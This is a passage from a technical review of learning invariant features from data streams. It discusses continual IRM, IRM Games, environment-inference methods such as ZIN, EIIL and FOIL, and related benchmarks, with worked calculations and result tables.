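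An online search would also be slow. Suppose each perturbation needed 20,000 steps, which is the memory length of the variance for a colour feature. Then 1,000 perturbations would use 20 million examples, which would take about 230 days at one example per second. Even with the offline shortcut, a run took three to four hours on a 48-core server for a network with only two layers of features.

Javed and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that random search is inefficient in large networks. They suggest using sparser networks, targeting changes better or starting with easier problems. These improvements may not always be enough, because the computational limit that Zhou and colleagues identified, if their assumption holds, applies even when there is only one invariant direction to find.

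### When a weight moves for another reason

The control also illustrates a limit of any method that uses only the stream. If colour's rate of agreement with the target stays at 85% throughout the stream, the data contain no evidence that colour is spurious.

A very small change is nearly as hard to notice. If the agreement rate switched between 84% and 86%, the variance of the ideal colour weight would be about 0.006 instead of 0.16. Ordinary gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01 add noise with a variance of about 0.005 to every weight even when nothing changes (calculated here). A lower learning rate reduces this noise but also makes the weight slower to follow a real change.

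A more serious problem is that a weight can move even when its own feature is reliable. A feature is defined as spurious by its own relation to the target, but its weight in a joint model also depends on the other features. This difference doesn't matter in Online Coloured MNIST, because colour and digit are independent given the target. In the first section's regression, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are not. When the environment changes, the coefficient of the cause falls from 1/11 to 1/21, and that of the effect rises from 10/11 to 20/21. Both move by 10/231, so their variances are equal, and the method has no basis for preferring the cause. The cause's coefficient would stay at 1 if the effect were left out of the model, but the method only compares weights within one joint model.

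That regression also breaks the assumption that features are binary. Unlike with binary features, the variance of a continuous input's weight depends on the input's units. Expressing a length in centimetres instead of metres makes its weight 100 times smaller and the variance of that weight 10,000 times smaller, so a spurious feature could go unmasked because of the units chosen. Rescaling the inputs would remove this problem, but an online learner would have to estimate the scale of each input as data arrive.

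Weights are also less steady on real streams than on Online Coloured MNIST. *Stabilized Sparse Online Learning for Sparse Data* (2016) reports that online learners that set most of their weights to zero tend to end up with weights that vary greatly, and that the features they keep depend heavily on the order of the examples. In Online Coloured MNIST, every digit appears in about a tenth of the examples, so all the weights are updated regularly. The weight of a rare feature takes much longer to settle, and the variance measure cannot distinguish this slow settling from a changing relation.

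Research on concept drift, or change in data streams, distinguishes features that cause a change from features that change only in response. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) looks for the causes of drift by running a causal discovery algorithm on time-stamped examples. That step accounts for most of the method's running time and memory. Tracking one variance per weight takes far less of both, but it does not show which feature's relation changed first and which weights only adjusted to it.

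*Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022) distinguishes streams where the useful features are always present from streams where they come and go. In the first kind, a learner can treat any feature that disappears as spurious. Online Coloured MNIST is of this kind, since every example shows a digit. In the second kind, a feature that disappears may be either spurious or useful. The variance method has some protection here, because it leaves a feature's mean and variance unchanged while the feature is inactive.

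A single mask per feature cannot handle another complication Lesort describes, in which a feature is spurious for some classes but informative for others. Colour might be misleading for telling cars from bicycles but useful for recognising a third kind of object. The mask has to hide colour for every class or for none.

### What came after

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the Online Coloured MNIST results, and later work has mostly been on modified versions of the problem.

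*Learning Online-Aware Representations using Neural Networks* (Javed, 2020) generalises the backtracking idea into a method called learning with backtracking. A proposed change to the network can come from any source, including gradients. The learner runs the old and changed networks side by side for a while and keeps whichever has the lower regret. In a small test with ten states, two of which look alike but have different targets, gradient updates alone had not settled on a solution after four million steps. When the learner checked each proposal over 50 steps, the error fell to near zero, but the checks used nearly 90% of the learner's interactions with its environment.

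This version no longer looks for spurious features, and the ten-state test contains none. On the colour stream, the learner would accept a change that made better use of colour, because it would lower the regret. Javed reports that in the earlier work with White and Bengio, gradient-based proposals kept using the conspicuous non-causal features and not the more complex causal ones. Using gradients to speed up the search could therefore lead it to the features that the variance measure is meant to remove.

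Other researchers kept IRM and supplied more structure. Lesort trained networks on a sequence of ten tasks made from photographs, in which the colour of a small square revealed the class. The colours changed with every task, and the final test images had no square. The IRM version used a replay buffer and treated past tasks as environments, which gave it the grouping missing from the replay test on Online Coloured MNIST, but it still performed poorly. When every training image had a square, three other methods designed for changing conditions did better than plain replay, but their average accuracy stayed below 70%, compared with 96.73% for a model trained on photographs without squares. When at most 75% of the images had a square, plain replay and ordinary training did best. Alesiani and colleagues instead modify IRM for sequential environments.

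*Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026) comes closer to the original idea of separating what is stable from what changes. It deals with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. The method divides the feature space into two orthogonal parts, one where the relation to the reward stays fixed and one where it changes. Because the division applies to combinations of features, it can in principle separate a stable combination from a changing one even when every individual weight changes, as in the regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$.

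The learner uses the fixed part as prior knowledge and tracks the changing part rather than discarding it. With enough earlier data, its regret depends on the number of changing dimensions instead of the total. If ten of twelve dimensions were stable, it would have to track only two. However, the method learns which parts are fixed from a dataset collected beforehand, so it does not have to work this out from the stream.

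*Continual Causality*, a retrospective on a 2023 meeting about combining causal and continual learning, lists the work of Javed and colleagues among a few attempts to do so and states that it is still unclear how to combine the two fields.

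## Can invariance be learned when environments arrive one after another?

Alesiani and colleagues made the main attempt to train IRM on sequential environments. Their model learned to use colour much less, but it didn't learn to read the digits. The method passes on a probability distribution over the network's weights rather than relying on stored examples, because it is hard to know in advance how many examples a learner would need.

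### Rewriting the constraint

IRM requires the classifier $w$ to be optimal in every environment. At an optimum the gradient is zero, so Alesiani and colleagues replace the requirement with

$$\nabla_w R^e(w \circ \Phi) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e$$

The two conditions are equivalent if the risk is convex in $w$, as it is for a linear classifier with squared error or cross-entropy. Otherwise, a point with zero gradient may be only a local optimum. If $w$ is a single number and the constraint becomes a squared penalty, the result is IRMv1.

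The new form is easier to optimise, but it still covers every environment, and the learner can compute the gradient only in the current one. The learner therefore needs a substitute for the past environments.

### Passing on a distribution over weights

Bayes' rule supplies the stand-in. Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters and $D_t$ the data from environment $t$. Then

$$p(\theta \mid D_1, \dots, D_t) \;\propto\; p(\theta \mid D_1, \dots, D_{t-1})\; p(D_t \mid \theta)$$

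The distribution after one environment becomes the prior, or starting belief, for the next. The exact distribution is too complicated to compute for a neural network, so the method approximates it with a separate Gaussian for each weight. The learner therefore keeps two numbers per weight, a mean and a standard deviation. In each new environment it looks for the distribution $q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[\text{loss on } D_t\right] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, q_{t-1})$$

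The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the previous one, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If a weight's standard deviation stays at $\sigma$ while its mean moves from $\mu_{\text{old}}$ to $\mu$, the divergence is $(\mu - \mu_{\text{old}})^2 / 2\sigma^2$. The same change in the mean therefore adds a larger penalty when $\sigma$ is small, meaning the learner was more certain of the weight.

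In the colour example, the ideal weight on colour is 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second. The KL penalty for moving between them is about 33 if the old standard deviation was 0.1, but only 0.33 if it was 1. In both cases, the KL term pulls the weight back towards 1.39, not towards zero, so it preserves what the learner has already learned, including its use of colour. The weight-variance method in the previous section instead uses a change in weight as grounds for hiding a feature.

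Bayes' rule also gives the same final distribution whether the learner pools all the data or sees the environments one at a time, in any order. Exact updating would therefore discard the environment labels and, with enough data, lead to the ERM solution. Only the zero-gradient constraint can lead the method to an invariant predictor.

### Solving the problem

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) is a general technique for splitting a problem with shared variables into smaller ones. When all the environments are available, each gets its own copy of the classifier, and the method repeats four steps:

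1. Each environment adjusts its copy to reduce its own loss, with one penalty for differing from the shared classifier and another for a nonzero gradient.
2. The method averages the copies, with corrections, to get a new shared classifier.
3. For each environment, it adds the remaining difference from the shared classifier to a running total.
4. It adds the remaining gradient to a second running total.

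The totals feed back into the penalties in step 1, so the penalties grow for as long as a constraint is violated. Alesiani and colleagues note that this procedure has no general proof of convergence for their problem, although there are guarantees for convex functions.

In the sequential version, only the current environment has a classifier that is still being trained. The method averages it with the fixed, final classifier from the previous environment. Classifiers from environments before that affect the result only through their influence on later classifiers.

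The sequential version also weakens the constraint. Training on a single environment, here with the KL term added, already brings the gradient to zero, as with the IRMv1 penalty in Section 4, so the constraint changes nothing at the exact solution. The method then reduces to Bayesian updating, which leads back to ERM. Any invariance must come from the approximations, from the averaging with the previous classifier or from how the optimiser reaches its solution.

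### IRM Games

Alesiani and colleagues also adapt the method from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020), which gives each environment its own classifier and averages the classifiers to make predictions. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each so that the average works best on its own environment's data. At a Nash equilibrium, changing any one classifier alone cannot make the average work better on that classifier's environment. The paper proves that these equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed.

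In the colour example, colour fails this test because its best average weight is 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second. If the first environment's weight starts at 1.39, the second's must be 3.01 to bring the average to 2.20. The first then moves to −0.24 and the second to 4.63. The two weights keep moving apart, so a predictor based on colour alone has no equilibrium.

Ahuja and colleagues saw a similar conflict in training. On a coloured version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the model's accuracy swung between about 88%, when it used colour heavily, and 75%, when it hardly did. They stop training when accuracy is low, using a threshold they choose from the accuracy plot. With both environments available, the game reached 59.9% test accuracy on Coloured MNIST with a fixed representation and 49.1% with a learned one. IRM averaged 62.8% in the same comparison,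 but its results varied much more between runs.

The game works only if the first environment's classifier can be updated in response to the second's. In the sequential version the first classifier is frozen, so the second can be set to 3.01, which keeps the average at 2.20. The KL term penalises this move, but nothing pushes the weight in the other direction.

### What successive projections keep

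Alesiani and colleagues give another argument for the KL term, based on a distribution's support, the set of values to which it gives nonzero probability. Projecting a distribution $q$ onto a family $P$ means choosing the member of $P$ with the smallest divergence from $q$. The divergence is infinite if the chosen distribution's support includes values outside the support of $q$, so the projection can keep only values that both $q$ and the family allow. After a sequence of environments, only values that every environment allows should remain.

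This is correct but makes no practical difference for the Gaussians that the method uses. A Gaussian has positive probability density at every real number, so the supports of any number of Gaussians overlap everywhere, and the learner never rules out any weight.

The paper's appendix also describes the update as finding the distribution closest to both the previous one and the best one for the current environment. By this report's own calculation, the answer for two Gaussians with the same standard deviation is a Gaussian halfway between them. The weight on colour would be 1.79, the average of 1.39 and 2.20, which corresponds to 86% confidence. The update therefore keeps colour, which an intersection would have removed, and relies on it almost exactly as much as a colour-only predictor trained on pooled data, which learns 85% confidence.

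Distributions with limited support would not be enough either. The most accurate predictor in each environment uses both features, with a weight of 1.10 on the digit and either 1.39 or 2.20 on colour. If the learner kept only the most accurate predictor from each environment, the two sets would not overlap. To keep the digit-only predictor, the learner would have to remember every predictor that satisfied the IRM constraint, including those much less accurate than the best, but the loss term pushes the distribution away from these less accurate predictors.

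### Results on coloured images

Alesiani and colleagues tested the methods on coloured versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and EMNIST (handwritten letters). For MNIST, the task was to tell even digits from odd. They used the same label noise and range of colour reliability as the original Coloured MNIST. Each environment had 1,000 training images, and the learner made 100 passes over them in batches of 256.

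Besides ERM, IRMv1 and IRM Games, all trained on one environment after another, the comparison included four methods from continual learning, which tries to stop a network from forgetting earlier tasks:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.
- Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores some old examples and avoids updates that would make the model worse on them.
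- Meta-experience replay (MER) mixes old examples into training and favours updates that help on both old and new data.
- Variational continual learning (VCL) passes on a distribution over weights in the way described above, without any IRM constraint. A variant that also stores examples had the same accuracy in every test.

The table shows average accuracy on MNIST when the digit itself is coloured. Training accuracy is for two environments.

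| Method | Training | Test, 2 environments | Test, 6 environments | Test, 10 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual IRMv1 | 51.4% | 46.0% | 47.1% | 31.0% |
| Continual IRM with ADMM | 71.3% | 29.6% | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| Continual IRM Games | 69.1% | 27.9% | 27.5% | 25.2% |
| VCL | 89.3% | 24.9% | 15.4% | 10.8% |
| EWC | 87.4% | 15.7% | 15.6% | 17.7% |
| GEM | 87.4% | 15.7% | 15.6% | 17.7% |
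| MER | 87.3% | 14.8% | 15.3% | 15.5% |
| IRM Games | 86.3% | 12.8% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| ERM | 86.4% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| IRMv1 | 85.3% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 10.2% |

Continual IRMv1 has by far the highest test accuracy, at 46.0%, but this is below both the 50% expected from guessing and the 75% possible from the digit alone. Its training accuracy was only 51.4%, so it had learned almost nothing that predicts the label.

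A rough calculation can estimate how often a model uses colour and how often it uses the digit. The calculation assumes that the model uses colour on some images, classifies others perfectly from the digit and guesses on the rest. Colour gives the right label about 85% of the time in training and 10% at test, so the drop in accuracy from training to test shows how often the model uses colour. By this estimate, continual IRMv1 used colour on about 7% of images and the digit on practically none. The ADMM version used colour on 56% and the digit on 7%.

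The same variational form of IRMv1 did much better when both environments were available at once, with 71.0% accuracy in training and 66.6% at test. A model would get these accuracies by classifying about 76% of images by digit and 6% by colour, so the variational form can learn the digits. However, that run used 50,000 images instead of 2,000, so simultaneous access may not explain the whole difference.

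Alesiani and colleagues correctly conclude that their method does not rely exclusively on colour. They also conclude that ADMM is effective, but compared with continual IRMv1, it raised training accuracy by 20 points and lowered test accuracy by 16. They selected settings by performance on the test environment, and even with this help, no method beat a model that always gives the same answer.

All three continual IRM methods did worse with ten environments than with two, even though more environments should make it easier to identify colour as spurious. One possible reason is that the ten environments had to fit within the same range of colour reliability. If they were evenly spaced, neighbouring environments would differ by only about one percentage point. Another is that the chain of priors gives the learner no direct comparison between distant environments. The experiment does not distinguish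 between these explanations.

The pattern was similar on the other datasets. With two environments, continual IRMv1's test accuracy was 48.2% on Fashion-MNIST, 46.5% on KMNIST and 45.9% on EMNIST. It was 43.3% on MNIST images with colour in the background instead of the digit. The paper reports training accuracy only for the first test, so readers can't tell whether these models learned any shapes. VCL's test accuracy is 24.9% on all four datasets, with almost identical standard deviations, which would be surprising if the numbers came from separate runs.

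The continual-learning methods failed because they are designed to prevent forgetting, which doesn't correct a model's reliance on colour. A model that relies on colour does well in every training environment, so retaining more from earlier environments wouldn't improve it.

### What the sequential setting still requires

The method does not need access to all environments at once, and it stores no old examples. It still needs the data in separate blocks, because the boundaries between blocks mark when the learner should turn its current distribution into the prior for the next environment.

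The method also needs repeated passes over each environment's data. With 1,000 images in batches of 256, 100 passes give about 400 updates per environment, each using up to 256 images. A plain stream allows neither repeated passes nor batches. Alesiani and colleagues also combined their method with environment inference, but only with all the training data available from the start.

### Is keeping all the old data enough?

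Later work suggests that the order of the environments can matter even if the learner forgets nothing. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConCon, a dataset of computer-generated images of four objects. An image is positive if it contains both a sphere and a small cube. This rule holds in all three tasks, but each task also has its own shortcut. In the first, every positive image contains a blue object and no negative image does. In the second the shortcut is a metal object, and in the third it is a large object.

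The tasks come in two versions. In the strict version, one task's shortcut can appear in either class in the other tasks, so the shortcuts contradict each other. In the disjoint version, each shortcut appears only in its own task, so a model can solve all three tasks by looking for anything blue, metal or large. The table shows the accuracy of a standard image network on images where the shortcuts no longer help.

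| Training | Strict version | Disjoint version |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once | 95.7% | 50.0% |
| One after another, keeping all old images | 72.6% | 49.9% |
| One after another, replaying from a buffer of 100 | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| One after another, no memory | 50.0% | 48.1% |

In the strict version, ordinary training on all the tasks at once nearly matched the 97.0% scored by a network trained without shortcuts. IRM was unnecessary because the pooled data already contained counterexamples to each shortcut. In Coloured MNIST, however, colour is still the best single predictor after pooling.

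In the second row, the learner had the same images by the third task as in joint training, but it scored 23 points lower. Busch and colleagues explain that a learner that solves the first task with a shortcut may not recover the true rule later, even with enough data. But the effect depends on the model. A second system, which first identifies the objects and their properties, scored 70.8% with joint training and 69.9% when it kept all the old images.

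In the disjoint version every method failed, including joint training. Perfect memory cannot help if a combination of shortcuts explains all the stored data.

### Measuring reliance directly

Accuracy on altered test data is an indirect measure, because a model can score near 50% either by ignoring the shortcut or by learning nothing. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, take images that a model classifies correctly, change only the spurious feature (in one test, whether a photograph is in colour or greyscale) and count how often the model then gets them wrong.

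They found that reliance on such a feature can pass between tasks in both directions. Methods that protect old knowledge carried this reliance from a biased first task into an unbiased second one, while methods that adapt more freely lost performance on an unbiased first task after training on a biased second one. This is a problem for any method that uses the previous model as a prior, because a stronger prior also preserves old shortcuts.

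Their remedy stores examples in a memory balanced by class and by the spurious feature, then retrains the last layer on it after the final task. Lee and colleagues report that this always reduced bias in their tests, with at most a slight loss of accuracy. The method requires labels for the spurious feature. Busch and colleagues found that it reached only 49.5% accuracy with the standard network on the strict version of ConCon. No ConCon task contains counterexamples to its own shortcut, so balancing has to use images from other tasks.

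Other methods intervene inside the network. *BiasPruner* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2024) scores each unit by how much it contributes to learning spurious features, removes the highest-scoring units and keeps a separate subnetwork for each task. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) steers the network towards meaningful concepts. The paper reports better results than several continual-learning methods, both in accuracy on data with spurious features such as skin tone and in how well the parts of a bird photograph that drive a prediction match regions marked by people.

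### Removing a feature that someone has recorded

The clearest success comes from a method that knows which feature to remove. Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, deal with confounders such as a patient's age, which can affect both a medical image and the diagnosis. Their method splits each feature $z$ that the network computes into three parts:

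$$z = \beta_x x + \beta_y y + r$$

Here $x$ is the recorded confounder, $y$ is the label and $r$ is the remainder. The method subtracts only $\beta_x x$. Including the label in the regression helps keep the information in the feature that is needed for the diagnosis, even when age and diagnosis are correlated.

The method keeps a small running summary instead of storing the examples, and can use it to update the coefficients after every example. But the network keeps changing, so the summary is partly based on features the network no longer computes (see Section 4). Shah and colleagues accept this error and report that the estimate is reliable in practice.

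They tested it on artificial images that arrived in five stages, with both the confounder and the real signal changing over time. The model's accuracy averaged 2 percentage points from the best possible without the confounder, compared with 28 points for an ordinary network. Its accuracy stayed nearly constant as they gradually removed the confounder from the test images, so the model had learned to ignore it.

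The results on medical images were less clear. For skin lesions, with age as the confounder, a measure of dependence between the features and age fell from 0.086 to 0.048. PackNet, a continual-learning method that uses no information about age, reached 0.047, and all three values varied widely. For brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, the dependence on age and sex fell from 0.25 to 0.09.

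Unlike IRM, the method requires someone to identify the confounder in advance and record it for every training example.

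## Can the learner work out the environments for itself?

A plain stream does not identify the environment each example comes from, so the learner would have to estimate it from the data, a task known as environment inference. Several methods produce useful environments, but besides inputs and labels, they all need either side information, such as the time, or an assumption about which features are spurious. The published versions also train on a stored dataset rather than a stream.

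### Two worlds with the same pooled data

The calculation in Section 2 showed that IRM cannot penalise colour on pooled data. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, without further assumptions, no method can identify the invariant features from pooled inputs and labels. The paper's counterexample has two possible worlds, each with two equally large environments.

| | Digit agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label | Invariant feature |
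|---|---|---|---|
| Digit world | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% | Digit |
| Colour world | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% | Colour |

The pooled data are the same in both worlds. Digit and colour both match the label in 63.75% of examples, only colour matches in 21.25%, only the digit in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm given only these data must treat the two worlds alike, so it fails in at least one of them. With environment labels, IRM can use the digit in the digit world and colour in the colour world.

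The proof for the general case constructs a second data-generating process from any pooled dataset. This process draws the spurious feature first, then the label with the probabilities observed for each value of that feature, and then the original invariant feature given both. The pooled distribution is exactly the same even though the spurious feature now directly causes the label, so collecting more pooled data does not help.

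A stream contains more information than this, because each example arrives at a known time. If the environments last long enough, colour's agreement rate visibly changes over time in the digit world, and the digit's agreement rate visibly changes in the colour world.

### What side information has to supply

ZIN is also the name of the method that Lin and colleagues propose. It uses side information $z$, such as the time or place of each example, to learn the environments. A small network $\rho$ takes $z$ and divides the example among $K$ environments, in shares $\rho_1(z), \dots, \rho_K(z)$ that add up to 1. The loss in environment $k$ weights each example by its share:

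$$R_k(w \circ \Phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_k(z_i)\,\ell\big(w(\Phi(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

The objective is

$$\min_{w,\,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[R_k(w\circ\Phi) - R_k(w_k\circ\Phi)\right]$$

$R$ is the ordinary average loss, and $w_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. The bracket measures how much this separate classifier improves on the shared one. Training chooses $\rho$ to maximise the penalty, so a representation avoids the penalty only if no split based on $z$ lets separate classifiers improve on the shared one.

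In the colour example, let $z$ be the time. Fitting colour separately before and after the change point lowers its average loss from 0.423 to 0.413, so colour's penalty is 0.010. The digit's penalty is zero. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 24, the digit alone scores better than colour alone or both features together.

Lin and colleagues prove that the method finds the invariant features if two conditions hold:

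- Once the invariant features are known, no split based on $z$ helps to predict the label.
- For every spurious feature, some split based on $z$ changes its relation to the label.

Both conditions are also necessary under the proof's other assumptions. The proof covers models that select features from a list and extends to linear combinations, but it does not cover neural networks that build their own features. Time violates the condition on invariant features if the labelling process changes during the stream, and it violates the condition on spurious features if a misleading relation never changes. Because $\rho$ can be any function of time, it can put spring and autumn in one group and summer in another. The basic version of Continuous Invariance Learning misses this pattern.

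The experiments support the conditions. In one simulation, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 99.9% of cases in the first half of the period and 70% in the second, while the invariant feature agreed in 90% of cases throughout. Accuracy in the worst of four test environments was 57.3% for ERM, 85.4% for ZIN and 85.5% for IRM given the true environments.

In a second simulation, every example had two coordinates, and the spurious relation varied along only one of them. The table shows how ZIN's accuracy depended on the choice of $z$.

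| Side information | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Only the coordinate along which the relation varied | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Only the other coordinate | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| The inputs themselves | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| The inputs and the label | 71.1% | 58.9% |

Using the irrelevant coordinate alone was no better than ERM, whose worst accuracy was 16.6%. Adding an unnecessary coordinate to the useful one did no harm.

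On real house sales, Lin and colleagues trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested on houses from the next 50 years, with the year of construction as $z$. ZIN's mean squared error was 0.33, against 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM with ten-year blocks. Because the test had no known spurious feature, ZIN's lower error cannot show whether the model ignored one.

In a test on photographs of faces, the task was to recognise smiles, and gender was misleadingly correlated with smiling. With one other annotation as $z$, such as whether a person looked young, ZIN's worst accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven annotations it rose to 67.3%, while IRM reached 75.0% when the researchers supplied gender. ZIN reduced the model's reliance on gender without using gender labels, but someone had to choose annotations that revealed how the correlation varied.

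### Splitting against a reference model

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use no side information. Their method, EIIL, starts from the mistakes of an ordinary model:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually with ERM.
2. Keep it fixed, and divide the training examples into two environments so that it violates the IRM condition as much as possible.
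3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or a similar method.

For the split, each example $i$ has its own adjustable probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. The method chooses these probabilities to maximise the size of the gradient

$$\left.\frac{d}{dw}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\right|_{w=1}$$

In the colour example, suppose the reference model uses only colour. As in Section 4, its gradient is negative for examples where colour agrees with the label and positive where it disagrees. These gradients cancel when the two kinds of example are mixed, so the best split puts all the agreeing examples in one environment and all the disagreeing ones in the other. The digit is then right 75% of the time in both environments, while colour is always right in one and always wrong in the other. This difference between 100% and 0%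 is a much stronger contrast than the original one between 90% and 80%.

On Coloured MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy without environment labels, compared with 65.5% for IRM with them and 13.8% for ERM. It also helped on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where ERM's worst-group accuracy was 60.3%. When Creager and colleagues passed the inferred environments to a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, worst-group accuracy rose to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when the method used the true groups. The inference worked better when they stopped training the reference model early, probably because networks learn the background before the bird.

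EIIL depends on the reference model using the wrong feature. If the reference model used the digit's shape, EIIL would sort examples by whether the shape agreed with the label, and IRM would discard the shape. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise in Coloured MNIST. EIIL matched or beat IRM when the noise was above 20%, but failed when it was below 10%, where ERM learns the digit's shape and already does well. When they wrote the reference model to use only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

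Lin and colleagues ran the same check on images from their colour world, where the digit is the spurious feature and matches the label only 10% of the time in the test data.

| Method | Test accuracy, digit world | Test accuracy, colour world |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |

EIIL removed colour in both worlds. In the simulations over time, its performance also depended on which feature was the better predictor in the pooled data. When the spurious feature was better, EIIL had a higher worst-case accuracy than ERM. When the invariant feature was clearly better, with 90% accuracy against an average of about 85% for the spurious feature, EIIL's worst-case accuracy was 16.8%, far below ERM's 57.3%.

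They also object to giving every example a free weight. This amounts to using the example's position in the dataset as $z$, which is enough to look up its label. The split could then put all examples labelled 1 in one environment and all those labelled 0 in the other. No feature is invariant across such environments, so the condition on invariant features fails. In the coordinate simulation, EIIL's worst accuracy was 58.7%, close to ZIN's 58.9% when $z$ contained the inputs and the label.

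The objection shows that EIIL has no general guarantee, but not that it always fails. The reference model stays fixed, so the split works against only the features that model uses. ZIN's implementation is also closer to EIIL than its formula suggests. It first trains an ordinary model while adjusting $\rho$ to maximise the gradient penalty, then fixes $\rho$ and trains for invariance. The main difference is that $\rho$ takes only $z$ as input, so it can't sort examples by whether a prediction was right.

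### How much data the inference needed

Alesiani and colleagues combined EIIL with IRMv1 on a single environment of Coloured MNIST, where colour matched the label 90% of the time.

| Training examples | IRMv1 alone, test | IRMv1 with EIIL, training | IRMv1 with EIIL, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 95.5% | 12.7% |
| 2,000 | 12.7% | 92.6% | 27.8% |
| 5,000 | 10.5% | 91.6% | 29.6% |
| 10,000 | 10.1% | 85.3% | 42.9% |
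| 20,000 | 10.1% | 77.2% | 57.4% |
| 50,000 | 9.7% | 73.9% | 67.2% |

With 50,000 examples, the model had mostly stopped using colour, but with 1,000, inferring the environments made no useful difference. Only about 100 of those 1,000 images have a colour that conflicts with the label, and a training accuracy above 90% means the model had memorised some of them. A reference model that memorises these exceptions no longer gets them wrong, so the method has few errors to use when splitting the data into environments.

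EIIL's success with one environment is surprising because colour's relation to the label never changed, so the data contained no evidence against colour. EIIL discarded colour because the reference model relied on it, and would have done the same if colour had been the true cause. By contrast, the model in Javed and colleagues' control experiment kept using colour when its reliability was constant.

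Alesiani and colleagues tested EIIL with two environments, both available from the start. It raised test accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.0% for IRMv1 and from 66.6% to 68.4% for their variational version.

### Keeping neighbouring moments together

*Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) presents FOIL, a forecasting method that uses the order of the data, which EIIL ignores. FOIL assumes that neighbouring moments usually belong to the same environment. It needs no side information beyond the order and no reference model trained in advance.

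Events missing from the inputs, such as a new epidemic, can also affect the target of a forecast. Liu and colleagues assume that such an event shifts or stretches all the values in the forecast window. Their loss therefore rescales both the forecast and the true values to mean zero and standard deviation one before comparing them, so it mostly measures whether the forecast has the right shape. A second, ordinary loss keeps the overall level accurate.

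Training starts with random environment labels and repeats these steps:

1. Update the representation and the main forecaster to reduce the average loss plus the REx penalty.
2. Hold the representation fixed, and fit a separate final layer to each environment.
3. Move each moment to the environment whose final layer predicts it best.
4. Give each moment the most common label among itself and its neighbours, up to $r$ steps before and after.

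In the fourth step, an isolated moment takes the environment label of the moments around it. Without this relabelling, the forecasts on every dataset were worse than those made with no inferred environments. Inferred environments can therefore make forecasts worse if they follow the noise in individual examples.

Liu and colleagues tested FOIL on exchange rates, influenza-like illness and two sets of electricity transformer temperatures. Averaged over six forecast lengths, FOIL reduced mean squared error by 76% to 85% for Informer, an older forecasting network, and by 10% to 31% for PatchTST, a stronger one. The table shows the errors of several methods that used Informer. RevIN standardises each input window and reverses the scaling in the forecast.

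| Method | Exchange rates | Illness | Transformer 1 | Transformer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.782 | 3.974 | 0.965 | 3.070 |
| IRM with equal time blocks | 0.716 | 3.608 | 0.495 | 2.910 |
| EIIL | 0.540 | 3.251 | 0.673 | 1.252 |
| RevIN | 0.169 | 1.350 | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| EIIL and RevIN | 0.170 | 1.205 | 0.097 | 0.343 |
| FOIL | 0.136 | 1.047 | 0.088 | 0.210 |

FOIL had the lowest error on all four datasets, about 10% below the best alternative. However, FOIL includes RevIN, and RevIN alone achieved 90% to 99% of FOIL's improvement over ERM. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the scale of the data rather than from learning invariance.

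The inferred environments were plausible. When Liu and colleagues allowed two environments for the illness data, one contained mostly winter data and the other mostly summer data, and more of the data from the 2009 influenza pandemic went into the winter one. But these tests had no known spurious feature either, so the lower error does not show that the model learned to ignore spurious features.

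The vote would also need changing for data like Coloured MNIST. Suppose one final layer is 80% confident in colour and the other 90%. The 90% layer has the lower loss on every example where colour agrees with the label, and the higher loss on the rest. Most examples agree in both environments, so a vote would usually assign every moment to the 90% layer. Summing each layer's losses over neighbouring examples would preserve the size of the difference between them, but it would take about 70 to 80 examples for the correct layer to lead by odds of 20 to 1 on average.

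### What would have to change on a stream

None of the three methods is online.

| Method | Full dataset | Repeated passes | Reference model | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIN | Yes, though it can train in batches | Yes, 4,000 in the simulations | An ordinary model, trained together with the split | Suitable side information |
| EIIL | Yes | Yes | Yes, trained beforehand | ERM uses the spurious feature |
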